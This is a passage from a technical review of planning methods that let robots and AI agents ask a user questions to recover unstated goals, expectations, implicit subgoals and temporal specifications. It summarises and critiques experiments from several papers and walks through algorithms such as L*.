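The algorithm is complete, meaning it always finds a plan for the true goal if one exists. In the worst case it asks about every unstated condition in E, and the answers identify the true goal exactly. Poor scores can lead to unnecessary questions but not to a missed plan. The guarantee requires correct answers. If the user wrongly says that a condition doesn't matter, the robot drops it for good. If the user wrongly says that it does, the robot can report that a possible task is impossible.

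Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Classical planning is already this hard, and the proof turns any planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The robot's model and the true goal come from the original problem. The user believes that a single magic action achieves the whole goal, and offers that action as the plan. The robot may ask about every fluent, so it can learn the goal easily, but it still has to solve the original problem to find a real plan. The proof therefore shows that planning makes the problem hard, but not how hard it is to keep the number of questions low.

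### How many questions it needed

Mechergui and Sreedharan used 25 test problems, five from each of five domains, and ran each problem ten times. To give the simulated user mistaken beliefs, they removed preconditions and "delete effects" (effects that make fluents false) from the actions.

| Domain | Instances with no questions | Average questions in the other instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 6.4 of 7, 2.6 of 3, 5.9 of 7, 3.8 of 4, 7.3 of 8 |
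| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 14.0 of 25, 6.7 of 24 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.8 of 12, 9.8 of 12, 10.3 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

In the 13 instances without questions, the robot could achieve everything the user expected, so it stopped at step 2. Most of the savings therefore come from a single planning attempt, not from the scores. Mechergui and Sreedharan didn't report how much longer these plans were than plans for the true goal alone.

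The algorithm saved few questions in Blocksworld. *Learning human goal specifications through queries in planning* attributes this to the small number of conditions there. Another likely reason is that facts about blocks often exclude each other. If the user's model leaves out that the robot lets go of a block when stacking it, the user will expect the block to be both on the stack and in the robot's hand. No plan can achieve that, so the robot has to ask. The savings were also small in the three Logistics instances that needed questions.

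The only comparison was with a program that asks about every condition. A robot that asked in random order but followed the same stopping rules would also have saved some questions, so the results don't show how much the scoring helped. In the tests, the true goal was always achievable because it was the original goal of a solvable problem, so the robot never had to discover that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

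Each complete run took between 0.7 and 35 seconds, which is fast enough for a conversation. But a program answered all the questions, and always correctly. A person might not be willing to answer 29 questions about a task they had just requested.

### If the agent is wrong about the user

The method assumes the robot knows exactly what model the user has of it. Sikes and Sreedharan make the same assumption in their version for language models. Mechergui and Sreedharan have also extended the approach to MDPs.

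If the robot has the wrong model, it may calculate the wrong E. Suppose the user believes that the jar on the top shelf contains good leaves, but the robot's model has the user believing they are ordinary. When the robot simulates the instructions, the condition *good leaves used* never becomes true, so it isn't in E. The robot won't ask about it, and may serve poor tea while treating the plan as guaranteed. An extra condition in E is less serious, because it can lead to needless questions or unnecessary steps but doesn't leave out anything the user wants.

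The robot can't avoid the problem by assuming that the user shares its beliefs about the world. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested how beliefs affect feedback in a randomized trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan an elf's route across a grid to a cookie while avoiding holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery near the holes. Everyone then chose between routes, corrected routes by dragging them, and placed obstacles to make the elf's planner find another way. They never saw the elf follow a route, so they couldn't correct their beliefs.

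The goal was the same for everyone, but the two groups' feedback differed by about one standard deviation. An agent that assumed the ground was stable might conclude from the second group's answers that people like long walks. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on the type of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections wouldn't remove it.

Participants were also asked how likely the elf was to slip. Changes in this belief accounted for a little over half of the effect when the pictures showed grass, and about a third when they showed ice. The rest may partly reflect participants responding the way they thought they were supposed to, given the instructions. The two descriptions were also extreme opposites, so everyday misunderstandings may have smaller effects.

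### Asking about the user's model

The robot can also try to learn the user's model by asking questions. *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) gives the example of a person whose old robot has been replaced by a new one. The new robot has to lower its torso and tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may fall over. It doesn't know whether the person is aware of each requirement, so there are four possible user models, or 2ⁿ for n uncertain conditions.

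The robot describes a situation and asks whether it could reach a goal from there. To find out whether the person knows that the arm must be tucked in, it could ask, "If I'm in room A with my torso lowered and my arm out, can I get to room B?" Because the torso is already lowered, a "no" can only mean that the person knows about the arm. This works if the person thinks the robot has no way to tuck in its arm. Otherwise they would say yes whether or not they knew, and the robot has to ask instead whether it could move to room B without doing anything else first.

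The robot can also ask the person for a plan. The answer "move" shows that they don't know about the arm, and "tuck in your arm, then move" shows that they do. A plan can settle more than one condition, so the robot can sometimes combine two questions.

In tests on four planning domains, combining questions saved less than one question on average. The robot needed 3.7 or 3.8 questions for four uncertain conditions and about 9.4 for ten. Yes-or-no answers leave little room for improvement, because identifying one of 2ⁿ equally likely models takes at least n such answers on average. In about half the questions, the robot asked the person to check a plan. It needed up to 30 seconds to prepare a set of questions, but could do this before meeting the person.

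Grover and colleagues simulated these answers too. They assume that the person's real model is one of the candidates. For most of their questions, they also assume that the person always finds the shortest plan, so someone who tucks in the robot's arm out of habit would lead their method to a wrong conclusion.

Learning the user's model can also take more questions than it saves. A robot with ten uncertain conditions would ask roughly nine questions before starting on the goal, and in 13 of Mechergui and Sreedharan's 25 instances the goal needed no questions. Learning the model is more worthwhile if the robot will work with the same person again, because it can use the same model for later tasks. What it learns about one movement also applies to movements between any two rooms.

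If a robot can't narrow the models down to one, it could simulate the user's plan in each and combine the expected end states. The combined set would contain the true goal as long as one of the models was right, but it would also give the robot more conditions to achieve or ask about.

### Changing the environment instead

A designer who controls the robot's surroundings may not need to ask the user anything. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026), in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, look for the smallest set of changes to the environment that will bring the result closer to what the user expects. They measure the gap by goal state divergence, the set of fluents that are true in only one of the two end states.

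In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. The designer could have removed the hose. Moving it further away would make the robot less likely to use it but wouldn't rule it out. Sikes (2025) explains in a thesis of the same title that some plan would still involve fetching the hose.

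This method also requires the user's model, but not the plan the user has in mind. It calculates the smallest and largest divergence that could result from pairing a plan in the user's model with one in the robot's. It then looks for changes that reduce the smallest to zero and keep the largest below a limit. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the algorithm took between 4 and 118 seconds on small planning problems, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for trying every set of changes. Because the researchers designed these problems to be solvable with at most five changes, the tests measured speed, not how often suitable changes exist.

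Changing the environment avoids interrupting the user, and it can prevent an accident that nobody would have thought to ask about. But it treats every departure from the user's expectations as a fault, including improvements the user would welcome. It can also take away something useful. Removing the hose keeps the robot from starting that fire, but also from using the hose for jobs where a watering can is too small.

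## Expectations and hidden subgoals in uncertain environments

Goal alignment relies on a plan from the user and on actions whose outcomes are certain. In an MDP, one policy can lead to many end states, so the agent can't simulate the user's plan once and list everything the user expects to be true at the end. The user may also have written a reward function instead of a plan. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore describe what the user expects in terms of the states the agent visits along the way.

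### Expectations as limits on visits

An expectation is a limit on how often a policy visits a set of states. If x is the policy's occupancy measure, the policy satisfies the expectation when

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} \sum_a x(s,a) \;\circ\; k$$

is true, where S_e is the set of states, k is a number and ∘ is one of <, ≤, =, ≥ and >. "Never enter this room" sets the total to 0, and "get to the goal" requires it to be above 0. For limits in between, k is a share of the agent's time, so the count on the left has to be multiplied by 1 − γ.

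In the rent example, the policy that tries the card first leaves the account empty for 0.81 of the 10 discounted periods, or 8.1% of the time. It would satisfy a customer who expects the account to be empty at most 10% of the time, but not one who expects it never to be empty.

Mechergui and Sreedharan don't claim that people think in these terms. They also consider why users would write a reward function instead of listing their expectations. A few lines of code can assign rewards to a huge number of states, whereas a list might never end. Users may also leave out states they believe are impossible, such as a robot standing on the table when they don't know the robot can jump.

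### When no reward function is right

The user accepts a reward function if every policy they think the agent might choose would satisfy their expectations in their model of the agent. The function is misspecified if some optimal policy in the agent's model violates one of those expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes every reward function the user would accept is misspecified.

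The proof uses an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but has the switches reversed, believing that the left one leads there when the right one does. The agent can do nothing after pressing a switch, so its only reward is r(left) or r(right).

- The user accepts the reward function only if they expect the agent to press the left switch, which requires r(left) ≥ r(right). (If the two are equal, the user has to assume that the agent will happen to choose left.)
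- The function works in the agent's model only if pressing the left switch is not optimal, which requires r(right) > r(left).

No function meets both conditions. A reward for the right switch would make the agent safe, but the user would reject it as dangerous.

The example depends on attaching rewards to actions and giving none in the end states. A reward of 1 for being in the safe state would be right in both models. But the same problem can arise with rewards for states. Suppose a user wants a guide robot to stop at the cathedral and then go to the museum, and the reward depends only on where the robot is each hour. The user believes that the robot can either go straight to the museum or stop at the cathedral for exactly one hour first. In fact, it can stay at the cathedral indefinitely. The user will expect the stop only if an hour at the cathedral is worth more than an hour at the museum,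 but with those rewards the robot never leaves.

This is a problem for methods that look for one true reward function, such as inverse reward design. That method assumes that a designer with true goal g writes the reward function r̃ with probability

$$P(\tilde r \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta V_g(\pi_{\tilde r})}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V_g(\pi_{r'})}}$$

where π with a subscript is the best policy for that reward function in the training environment, and V_g is its value under the true goal. This is the Boltzmann model, with reward functions as the options. The method allows r̃ to be wrong outside the training environment but assumes that g is right everywhere. If the training environment is the world as the user imagines it, and the agent then acts in the real world, there may be no such g.

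The theorem rules out such methods only as a general solution, although Mechergui and Sreedharan state this without the qualification. They point out that recovering the user's reward function is enough when it leads to the same visits in both models. Alice's dislike of overnight flights means the same thing in any environment, so one reward function can express it.

Expectations carry over from one model to the other. For example, the instruction "end in the safe state" makes sense whichever switch leads there. The agent must then find a policy that satisfies the user's expectations in its own model, or establish that none exists.

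### Working back from the reward function

The agent knows the reward function but not the expectations behind it. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for two kinds of expectation: forbidden states, which the agent must never visit, and required states, which it must have some chance of visiting. The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the user's model, and that the user accepts the reward function only if every optimal policy in that model would be satisfactory. It follows that:

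- a state can be forbidden only if no optimal policy in the user's model visits it;
- a state can be required only if every optimal policy in the user's model visits it.

Looking for states with high or low rewards would be less reliable, because people often reward intermediate steps to steer the agent and may give no reward to a state they think the agent is bound to visit.

To find the possible candidates, the agent first computes V*, the best value in the user's model. For each state sᵢ it then finds the largest and smallest values of

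$$\sum_a x(s_i,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) = V^*$$

where x must also satisfy the flow constraint with the user's transition probabilities. Both are linear programs, and the constraint on the value limits them to optimal policies. If the largest value is 0, the state is possibly forbidden. If the smallest value is above 0, the state is possibly required. (The published programs look slightly different but give the same result.)

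Suppose a user rewards an office robot with 1 for every period it spends at their desk. The user thinks that the only way there is through the hall. The robot knows that the hall is closed, but that the kitchen and the server room both have back doors that lead to the desk:

| State | In the user's model | In the robot's model | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desk | Goal | Goal | Possibly required |
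| Hall | Only way to the desk | Closed | Possibly required |
| Kitchen | Dead end | Leads to the desk | Possibly forbidden |
| Server room | Dead end | Leads to the desk | Possibly forbidden |

The robot's starting point is also possibly required, but the robot always visits it. The kitchen is on the list because in the user's model the robot had no reason to go there, so the reward function contains no evidence about whether the user would mind.

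### Choosing what to ask

The agent next looks for a policy in its own model that visits every possibly required state and avoids every possibly forbidden one. If no such policy exists, it needs to know which of these conditions to ask about. A further linear program allows exceptions but tries to keep them small:

$$\min_{x,\,d}\; \sum_i d_i$$

subject to the flow constraint with the agent's transition probabilities, d ≥ 0, and

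$$\sum_a x(s_i,a) = d_i \;\text{ if } s_i \text{ is possibly forbidden}, \qquad \sum_a x(s_i,a) + d_i \ge \varepsilon \;\text{ if } s_i \text{ is possibly required}$$

If a state may be forbidden, dᵢ is the number of visits to it. If a state may be required, dᵢ is the amount by which the number of visits falls short of ε, a small positive number. The agent asks the user about every state with a positive dᵢ.

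Both the conference version and the preprint of *Expectation Alignment* have 0 where this formula has ε. Visits and exceptions are never negative, so any policy would satisfy that constraint, and the required states would have no effect on the program. The constraint for states that the user has confirmed as required has the same problem. A positive ε is the natural correction because the text is clear that the agent must visit these states.

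In the office example, the hall needs an exception because the robot can't go there. The robot also needs an exception for either the kitchen or the server room, and these two options are tied. If the program picks the kitchen, the robot asks "Do I need to go through the hall?" and "Do I need to avoid the kitchen?" If the user answers no to both, the robot can go through the kitchen and doesn't have to ask about the server room. If the user wants it to stay out of the kitchen, the server room is the only way left, so the robot has to ask about that too.

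After each round of answers, the agent drops the conditions that don't matter and makes the confirmed ones required. It stops when it finds a policy that needs no exceptions, or when no policy can meet the confirmed conditions. In the worst case, it asks about every state. In the published pseudocode, the agent also gives up as soon as the list of candidates is empty, without checking whether the last answers made a plan possible, so an implementation needs to add that check at the end.

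The program keeps down the number of visits, not the number of questions. A route through one room where the robot tends to get stuck for several periods can involve more visits than a route through two rooms that it crosses quickly, although the second route requires an extra question.

Requiring a positive number of visits is also a weak condition. A policy that nearly always leaves the robot at its starting point but occasionally sends it to the desk satisfies "visit the desk", and the program does not rank better policies above it. Once the user has answered the agent's queries, the agent could solve a final linear program that maximizes the user's original reward within the confirmed conditions. In the office example, the resulting policy would send the robot straight to the desk.

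The method also assumes that users can work out the best policies in their own model, which people often can't. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan extend it to users who may have a suboptimal policy in mind. The value constraint then accepts every policy whose value is above a threshold. A state is possibly forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and possibly required if at least one visits it. This makes both lists longer, and the same state can be on both. If the threshold is low enough, the agent may have to ask about nearly every state. The experiments don't cover this version.

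### How well it worked

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the basic method on five kinds of grid, with four sizes of each and random positions for the goal and the forbidden states. They gave the simulated user a slightly altered version of each grid. In one kind, for example, the user didn't know about a movable walkway. These are the averages for the smallest and largest grids of each kind:

| Kind of grid | Size | Questions | Time | Expectations violated by the baseline |
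| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walkway | 4 × 4 | 2.2 | 8 s | 1.6 |
| | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4 × 4 | 2.4 | 10 s | 1.4 |
| | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 5 × 5 | 1.4 | 3 s | 1.4 |
| | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 5 × 5 | 3.0 | 13 s | 1.1 |
| | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| Maze | 3 × 3 | 1.7 | 6 s | 1.0 |
| | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

The number of questions was small compared with the number of states, which is 121 in an 11 × 11 grid, but it varied widely. For the largest maze, it averaged 7.5 with a standard deviation of 6.3. Each average should cover five random grids, but 12 of the 20 published averages, such as 14.25, can't be the average of five whole numbers. Those averages must cover some other number of runs, and the paper doesn't explain why.

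The baseline in the last column is a simplified form of inverse reward design. It gives a high reward to every possibly required state and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden one, and then plans. Its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new method's violated none.

This comparison provides little evidence about inverse reward design. The baseline can't query the user, and it omits the step that gives the original method its name, inferring a belief about the true reward. It also treats every candidate as real. In the office example, it would penalize the kitchen and the server room equally, and could easily pick the one the user wants the robot to avoid. The new method got correct answers from the simulated user, so it could never make this mistake. A fairer baseline would be active inverse reward design, which also queries the user.

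The second baseline was MMRQ-k, the minimax regret method for side effects, with questions about two features at a time. It solved none of the problems within the 30-minute limit for each, because it has to find all the dominating policies first. The test treated every feature as unknown, which is the worst case for MMRQ-k. MMRQ-k is also designed to find the best single question, which is harder than finding any question that helps. The result still shows that MMRQ-k is impractical for problems like these. As in the goal alignment tests, the method was not compared with random questions, so the results don't show whether the linear program chooses good questions.

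### Subgoals that seemed unavoidable

Expectation alignment requires the agent to know the user's model. Tulli and colleagues require only that it have a set of possible user models, and they look for a narrower kind of omission. In their tourist and metro example, the tourist doesn't mention crossing the river because every route they can imagine crosses it. A bottleneck is a state that lies on every possible path from the start to the goal. The tourist's implicit subgoals are the bottlenecks in their own model that they want the agent to visit.

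Every path on which the policy reaches the goal must pass through every implicit subgoal. This is stricter than *Expectation Alignment*, which requires only some chance of visiting these states.

However, a bottleneck has to be on every path to the goal, including slow ones, whereas the linear programs above consider only optimal policies. Suppose the tourist knows about a ring road but assumes that anyone would take the shorter way through the center. The center is then not a bottleneck, so the agent would never ask about it, but expectation alignment would list it as possibly required.

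Whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent can therefore replace each random action with a set of deterministic actions, one for each possible outcome. For the same reason, a finite number of cases covers every possible user model, even if there are infinitely many models. But that number is far too large to be useful. With 16 states, there are up to 2²⁵⁶ ways to choose which states can follow which. In the experiments, the agent had at most 20 user models to consider.

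To test whether a state is a bottleneck, Tulli and colleagues assign it a penalty larger than the reward for the goal and then find the best policy. If that policy's value is positive, some path reaches the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. Deleting the state and checking whether the agent can still reach the goal would give the same result. The agent repeats the test for every state in every user model and puts the bottlenecks on one list of candidates.

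### What the agent can achieve together

The agent may not be able to visit all the candidates on its way to the goal, so it looks for maximal achievable sets. These are sets of candidates that one policy can achieve, but that no policy could achieve if any other candidate were added. The agent starts with the full list and, if no policy achieves all of it, tries leaving out one candidate at a time, then two, and so on.

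To check a set of subgoals, the agent adds to each state a record of which ones it has visited. This doubles the number of states for each subgoal, so a grid with 64 states and 6 subgoals grows to 4,096 states. The agent earns a reward only if it reaches the goal after visiting all the subgoals. It then checks whether the best policy could ever reach the goal without visiting all of them.

When outcomes are uncertain, this check can reject a set of subgoals that the agent could achieve. Suppose one action leads through the subgoal 90% of the time and straight to the goal otherwise, while a second leads through the subgoal half the time and gets stuck otherwise. Only the second meets the definition, because the agent never reaches the goal without visiting the subgoal. But the first earns the reward more often, so the agent would test that action and conclude that the set is impossible. In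 the 2025 preprint, Tulli and colleagues subtract reward for reaching the goal without all the subgoals, which solves the problem if the penalty is large enough. The 2026 version omits this penalty.

The example also shows how odd the definition can be. A tourist might well prefer being certain to reach the museum, with a 90% chance of seeing the river, to a 50% chance of getting stuck.

### Planning the questions

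The agent can plan its questions by treating the conversation as an MDP, which Tulli and colleagues call the query MDP. A state records which candidates the user has confirmed and which they have ruled out. An action is a question about one candidate, and the answer is yes or no with equal probability. The conversation ends when one policy can achieve every candidate the user hasn't ruled out, or when no policy can achieve all the confirmed ones.

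If U is the set of candidates not yet asked about and K the set of confirmed ones, the expected cost of the remaining questions is 0 in these two cases, and otherwise

$$C(U,K) = \min_{s \in U} \Big[c(s) + P(\text{yes})\,C(U \setminus \{s\},\, K \cup \{s\}) + P(\text{no})\,C(U \setminus \{s\},\, K)\Big]$$

where c(s) is the cost of asking about s. The query MDP also includes a small reward for ending with a set that the agent can achieve quickly. It is always worth less than one question, so it only breaks ties.

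Suppose there are three bottlenecks, a, b and c, and the agent can achieve any combination that doesn't include both a and b. The maximal achievable sets are {a, c} and {b, c}. If each question costs 1, the choice of the first question matters:

| Strategy | What happens | Expected questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about a first | After "no", b and c are achievable together. After "yes", the agent has to ask about b. | 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 |
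| Ask about c first | Either answer leaves the conflict between a and b. | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Ask about everything | | 3 |

The agent never asks about c, because it can visit c whether or not the user wants it to. The probability that the user wants both a and b is one in four here, and in that case the agent reports that it can't do the task.

The query MDP treats the answers as unrelated, although all the user's subgoals come from a single model. If *a* is a bottleneck only in one possible user model and *b* only in another, no user can have both as implicit subgoals. A "yes" to *a* would then rule out *b*, but the query MDP would still have the agent ask about *b*.

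Each candidate is either confirmed, ruled out or not yet asked about, so n candidates give 3ⁿ possible states of the conversation, or 27 for three candidates and about 59,000 for ten. To keep the problem small, Tulli and colleagues deal separately with candidates that the agent can't achieve even on their own. They prove that asking about these first, in any order, is optimal. A "yes" to any of them ends the conversation, and the agent can't start on the task until it has asked about them all.

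The result relies on both answers being equally likely. Suppose a and b conflict as before, the user wants each with probability 90%, and the agent can't achieve a third candidate, u, which the user wants with probability 10%. Asking about u first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about a first, and then about b if the user wants a, takes 2.09, because the conflict usually ends the questioning before the agent asks about u.

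### Fewer questions, but small grids

Tulli and colleagues compared their strategy with an agent that asks about every bottleneck. They used four kinds of grid, with 20 possible user models and obstacles on 10% of the squares, and ran each setting three times. The table shows the average number of questions out of the number that the other agent asked:

| Kind of grid | 4 × 4 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
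| Maze | 2.6 of 3.9 | 3.8 of 6.8 | 3.2 of 11.6 |
| Four rooms | 2.0 of 3.7 | 3.2 of 3.7 | 3.2 of 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 of 4.8 | 4.3 of 7.7 | 3.2 of 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 of 4.8 | 4.1 of 6.9 | 3.2 of 11.6 |

The savings tend to grow with the size of the grid, except in the four-room grids, where the larger grids had few bottlenecks. The individual figures are less reliable than this trend. On the 4 × 4 grids, the difference was statistically significant only for four rooms and rocks, and none of the significance levels given for the 6 × 6 grids were below 0.05. The paper also lists a saving of 0% for four rooms on the 4 × 4 grid, which doesn't fit the averages of 2.0 and 3.7.

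Computing time is a more serious limit. The 4 × 4 grids took a few seconds, but the search for achievable sets on an 8 × 8 grid took more than five minutes on a server with 64 processor cores. Asking about the unachievable candidates separately made this at most about 5% faster. More obstacles also slowed the method down, since they create more bottlenecks. In a test with 10 user models, the total time was 4 to 9 seconds when 10% of squares had obstacles and 13 to 51 seconds when 15% did. A real city has far more than 64 places, so preparing for a trip could take much longer than the five minutes a tourist might accept.

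The 2025 preprint left user studies to future work. The 2026 version includes one, with 54 people recruited online. Each participant interacted with two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single question chosen by the algorithm. They then watched each robot carry out the task and said which one they would buy. For 28 of them, the task was a trip to a museum, and they wanted to pass the port because they thought they needed a ferry. The other 26 wanted coffee and assumed the robot could reach only the dark roast.

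Thirty-seven participants (68.5%) preferred the robot that asked one question, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The preference was clearer for the museum trip (20 of 28), where the other robot asked 22 questions, than for the coffee (17 of 26), where it asked five. The coffee result alone could be chance. Perhaps more surprisingly, the other 17 participants preferred the robot that asked more questions. The study didn't include a robot that asked nothing or one that asked a single random question, so its results don't show how much of the preference was for a good question and how much was for a short conversation.

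Participants' answers matched the ones that led to the best plan only 68% of the time, and nearly everyone gave a different answer about loading the coffee beans. Tulli and colleagues take this as a sign that people's assumptions differ from the robot's, which is the situation their method is designed to handle. But the method assumes that users can say correctly whether they want a given state. If users answer according to what they think is possible, the agent will record subgoals that the users don't have.

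## Learning goals about the order and timing of events

The tourist's hidden subgoals were places to pass on the way to the museum, in any order. Other goals depend on order, such as "set the table before serving", or on timing, such as "never enter the kitchen while it is wet". A set of final conditions can't express either kind. A robot that serves dinner and then sets the table ends in the same state as one that does them in the right order. If the kitchen floor has dried by the end, the final state doesn't show whether the robot crossed it while it was wet.

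A reward function can express both goals, because the state when the robot serves shows whether the table is set, and the state when it enters shows whether the floor is wet. This works only if the state records the relevant facts. If the robot also has to taste the soup before serving it, but the state has no fluent for tasting, no reward defined on states and actions can enforce that order. A designer could add the fluent, but would have to know beforehand which events matter to the user, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

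### Formulas and automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a whole run, meaning the sequence of facts that are true at each step. The version for runs that end is called LTLf. It adds four main operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

| Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
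| p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The kitchen rule is G ¬(*enter kitchen* ∧ *wet floor*). The dinner rule is

$$(\neg \textit{serve}\;\, \mathbf{U}\;\, \textit{set}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}\,\textit{serve}$$

The first part forbids serving until the robot sets the table, and the second requires it to serve at some point.

Every LTLf formula can be turned into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the same runs. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the run one step at a time. It accepts the run if it ends in an accepting state. If exactly one of the two events happens at each step, this automaton is equivalent to the dinner rule:

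| State | Next state after "set" | Next state after "serve" | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Table set | Spoiled | No |
| Table set | Table set | Served | No |
| Served | Served | Served | Yes |
| Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled | No |

The automaton's state records past events, which the final conditions did not. It records only what matters for the goal, so the automaton doesn't distinguish between setting the table once and setting it twice.

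### Angluin's L* algorithm

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, the standard method for learning an automaton by asking questions. The learner uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular sequence is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

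The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a sequence of events so far, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry records whether the sequence followed by the continuation is acceptable. Rows with the same entries count as the same state. The table is closed if adding any one event to a state's sequence always gives a row that matches an existing state. The learner can then build an automaton from the table and ask whether the automaton is correct.

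In Angluin's original version, the learner adds a counterexample and all its prefixes to the table as rows. It must then check that rows with the same entries still match when the same event is appended to each. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a version that doesn't need this check. The learner searches the counterexample for the point where its automaton treats two different situations as one, and adds one row and one column to separate them.

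On the dinner task, this version works as follows:

1. The learner asks about doing nothing, "set" and "serve". None is acceptable, so its first automaton has one state and rejects everything. The user gives the counterexample "set, serve".
2. Serving is acceptable after "set" but not at the start, so these must be different states. The learner adds the row "set" and the column "serve". As it fills in the table, it finds that "set, serve" matches neither state and makes it a third.
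3. The second automaton accepts any run in which the robot serves at some point after setting the table. The user gives the counterexample "serve, set, serve", where the first serving came too early.
4. The learner adds the row "serve" and the column "set, serve". The third automaton is correct.

These are the rows for the four states in the final table:

| Events so far | Stop here | Then "serve" | Then "set, serve" |
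| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | Yes |
| Set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set, serve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serve | No | No | No |

The run takes 3 equivalence queries and 17 membership queries. In general, if the smallest correct automaton has m states, there are |Σ| possible events and the longest counterexample has n steps, the learner needs at most m equivalence queries and

$$m^2(1 + |\Sigma|) + m \log_2 n$$

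membership queries. The bound is about 54 for the dinner task. It grows quickly when several facts can be true at once, since three facts give eight possible combinations at each step. For an automaton with 10 states, the bound would then be above 900.

LTLf and ordinary automata measure time in steps rather than minutes, so a rule such as "serve within ten minutes of cooking" requires an automaton with clocks. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) reviews how researchers have extended L* to such automata. Much of this work restricts the clocks, for example by allowing only one, but recent methods can learn deterministic automata with several clocks.

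### Doing without equivalence queries

A person can watch a robot serve dinner and judge whether it did so properly. But to answer an equivalence query, they would have to read an automaton, compare it with everything they want, and give a counterexample if the two differ. Few users could do this, and those who could might prefer to write the specification themselves.

One replacement is to test the automaton on random sequences, an idea that goes back to Angluin's work, including Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*. If the user's label for any of them differs from the automaton's, the learner has its counterexample. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, show that for the kth automaton it is enough to test

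$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d} + k \ln 2\right)$$

sequences. If all the tests agree, the learner can accept the automaton. With probability at least 1 − d, the automaton it ends up with is then wrong on at most a share ε of sequences drawn in the same way. With both numbers at 5%, confirming the third automaton in the dinner example would take 102 labels, six times as many as all the membership queries.

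The other replacement is to compare candidates with each other. The learner takes two formulas or automata that fit all the answers so far, finds a sequence on which they disagree, and asks the user about it. Either answer rules out at least one of them. If no such sequence exists, the two are equivalent and the learner can drop one without asking.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a learner for LTLf built on this idea. In its example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner's best formula allows a second pickup before the delivery and another formula doesn't, so the learner queries the user about "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects this sequence, and the other formula becomes the best one. The learner finds the correct formula after 20 labels,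 or 16 if the user also mentions that a delivery should follow each pickup.

An earlier method by Camacho and McIlraith (2019) finds the smallest formula that fits the examples, presents it in an equivalence query, and starts a new search after each counterexample. Roy and Huang instead list all formulas up to a given size once and cross off those that contradict each new label. They tested their learner on 36 target formulas, five times each. A simulated user labeled 10 random sequences at the start and then answered the learner's queries. The learner always found a correct formula if it kept going until no distinguishable rival was left. It needed 16.2 labels on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in four simulated environments that limited what could happen. These are the averages without an environment:

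| Size of formula | Example | Labels | Formulas generated | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | F a | 10.6 | 200 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | a U b | 11.4 | 1,000 | 0.01 s |
| 5 | G(a → F b) | 15.7 | 55,800 | 0.1 s |
| 6 | G(a → b U c) | 18.6 | 536,000 | 1.1 s |
| 7 | G((a ∧ b) → X c) | 20.9 | 3.9 million | 7.9 s |

Size counts the facts and operators in a formula, so the dinner rule has size 6. The number of labels grows slowly, because one label can rule out a large share of the candidates. Computation limits the learner more than labeling does. In one run that allowed formulas up to size 9, the learner generated 31.4 million formulas and used 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. These targets also involved at most three facts, and the learner was given each target's size to within one.

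Stopping early risked leaving the learner with a wrong formula. When it stopped after comparing its best formula with only three rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 trials without an environment and in 40 to 64 of 80 trials with one, depending on the order of the rivals. Random testing would have caught few of the failures in environments, since it exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas within 60 tests and 21 within 300. The formulas it missed were wrong on at most 0.2% of random runs, but an agent with a goal doesn't act at random, and its plan could lead straight to one of the rare runs on which the formula is wrong.

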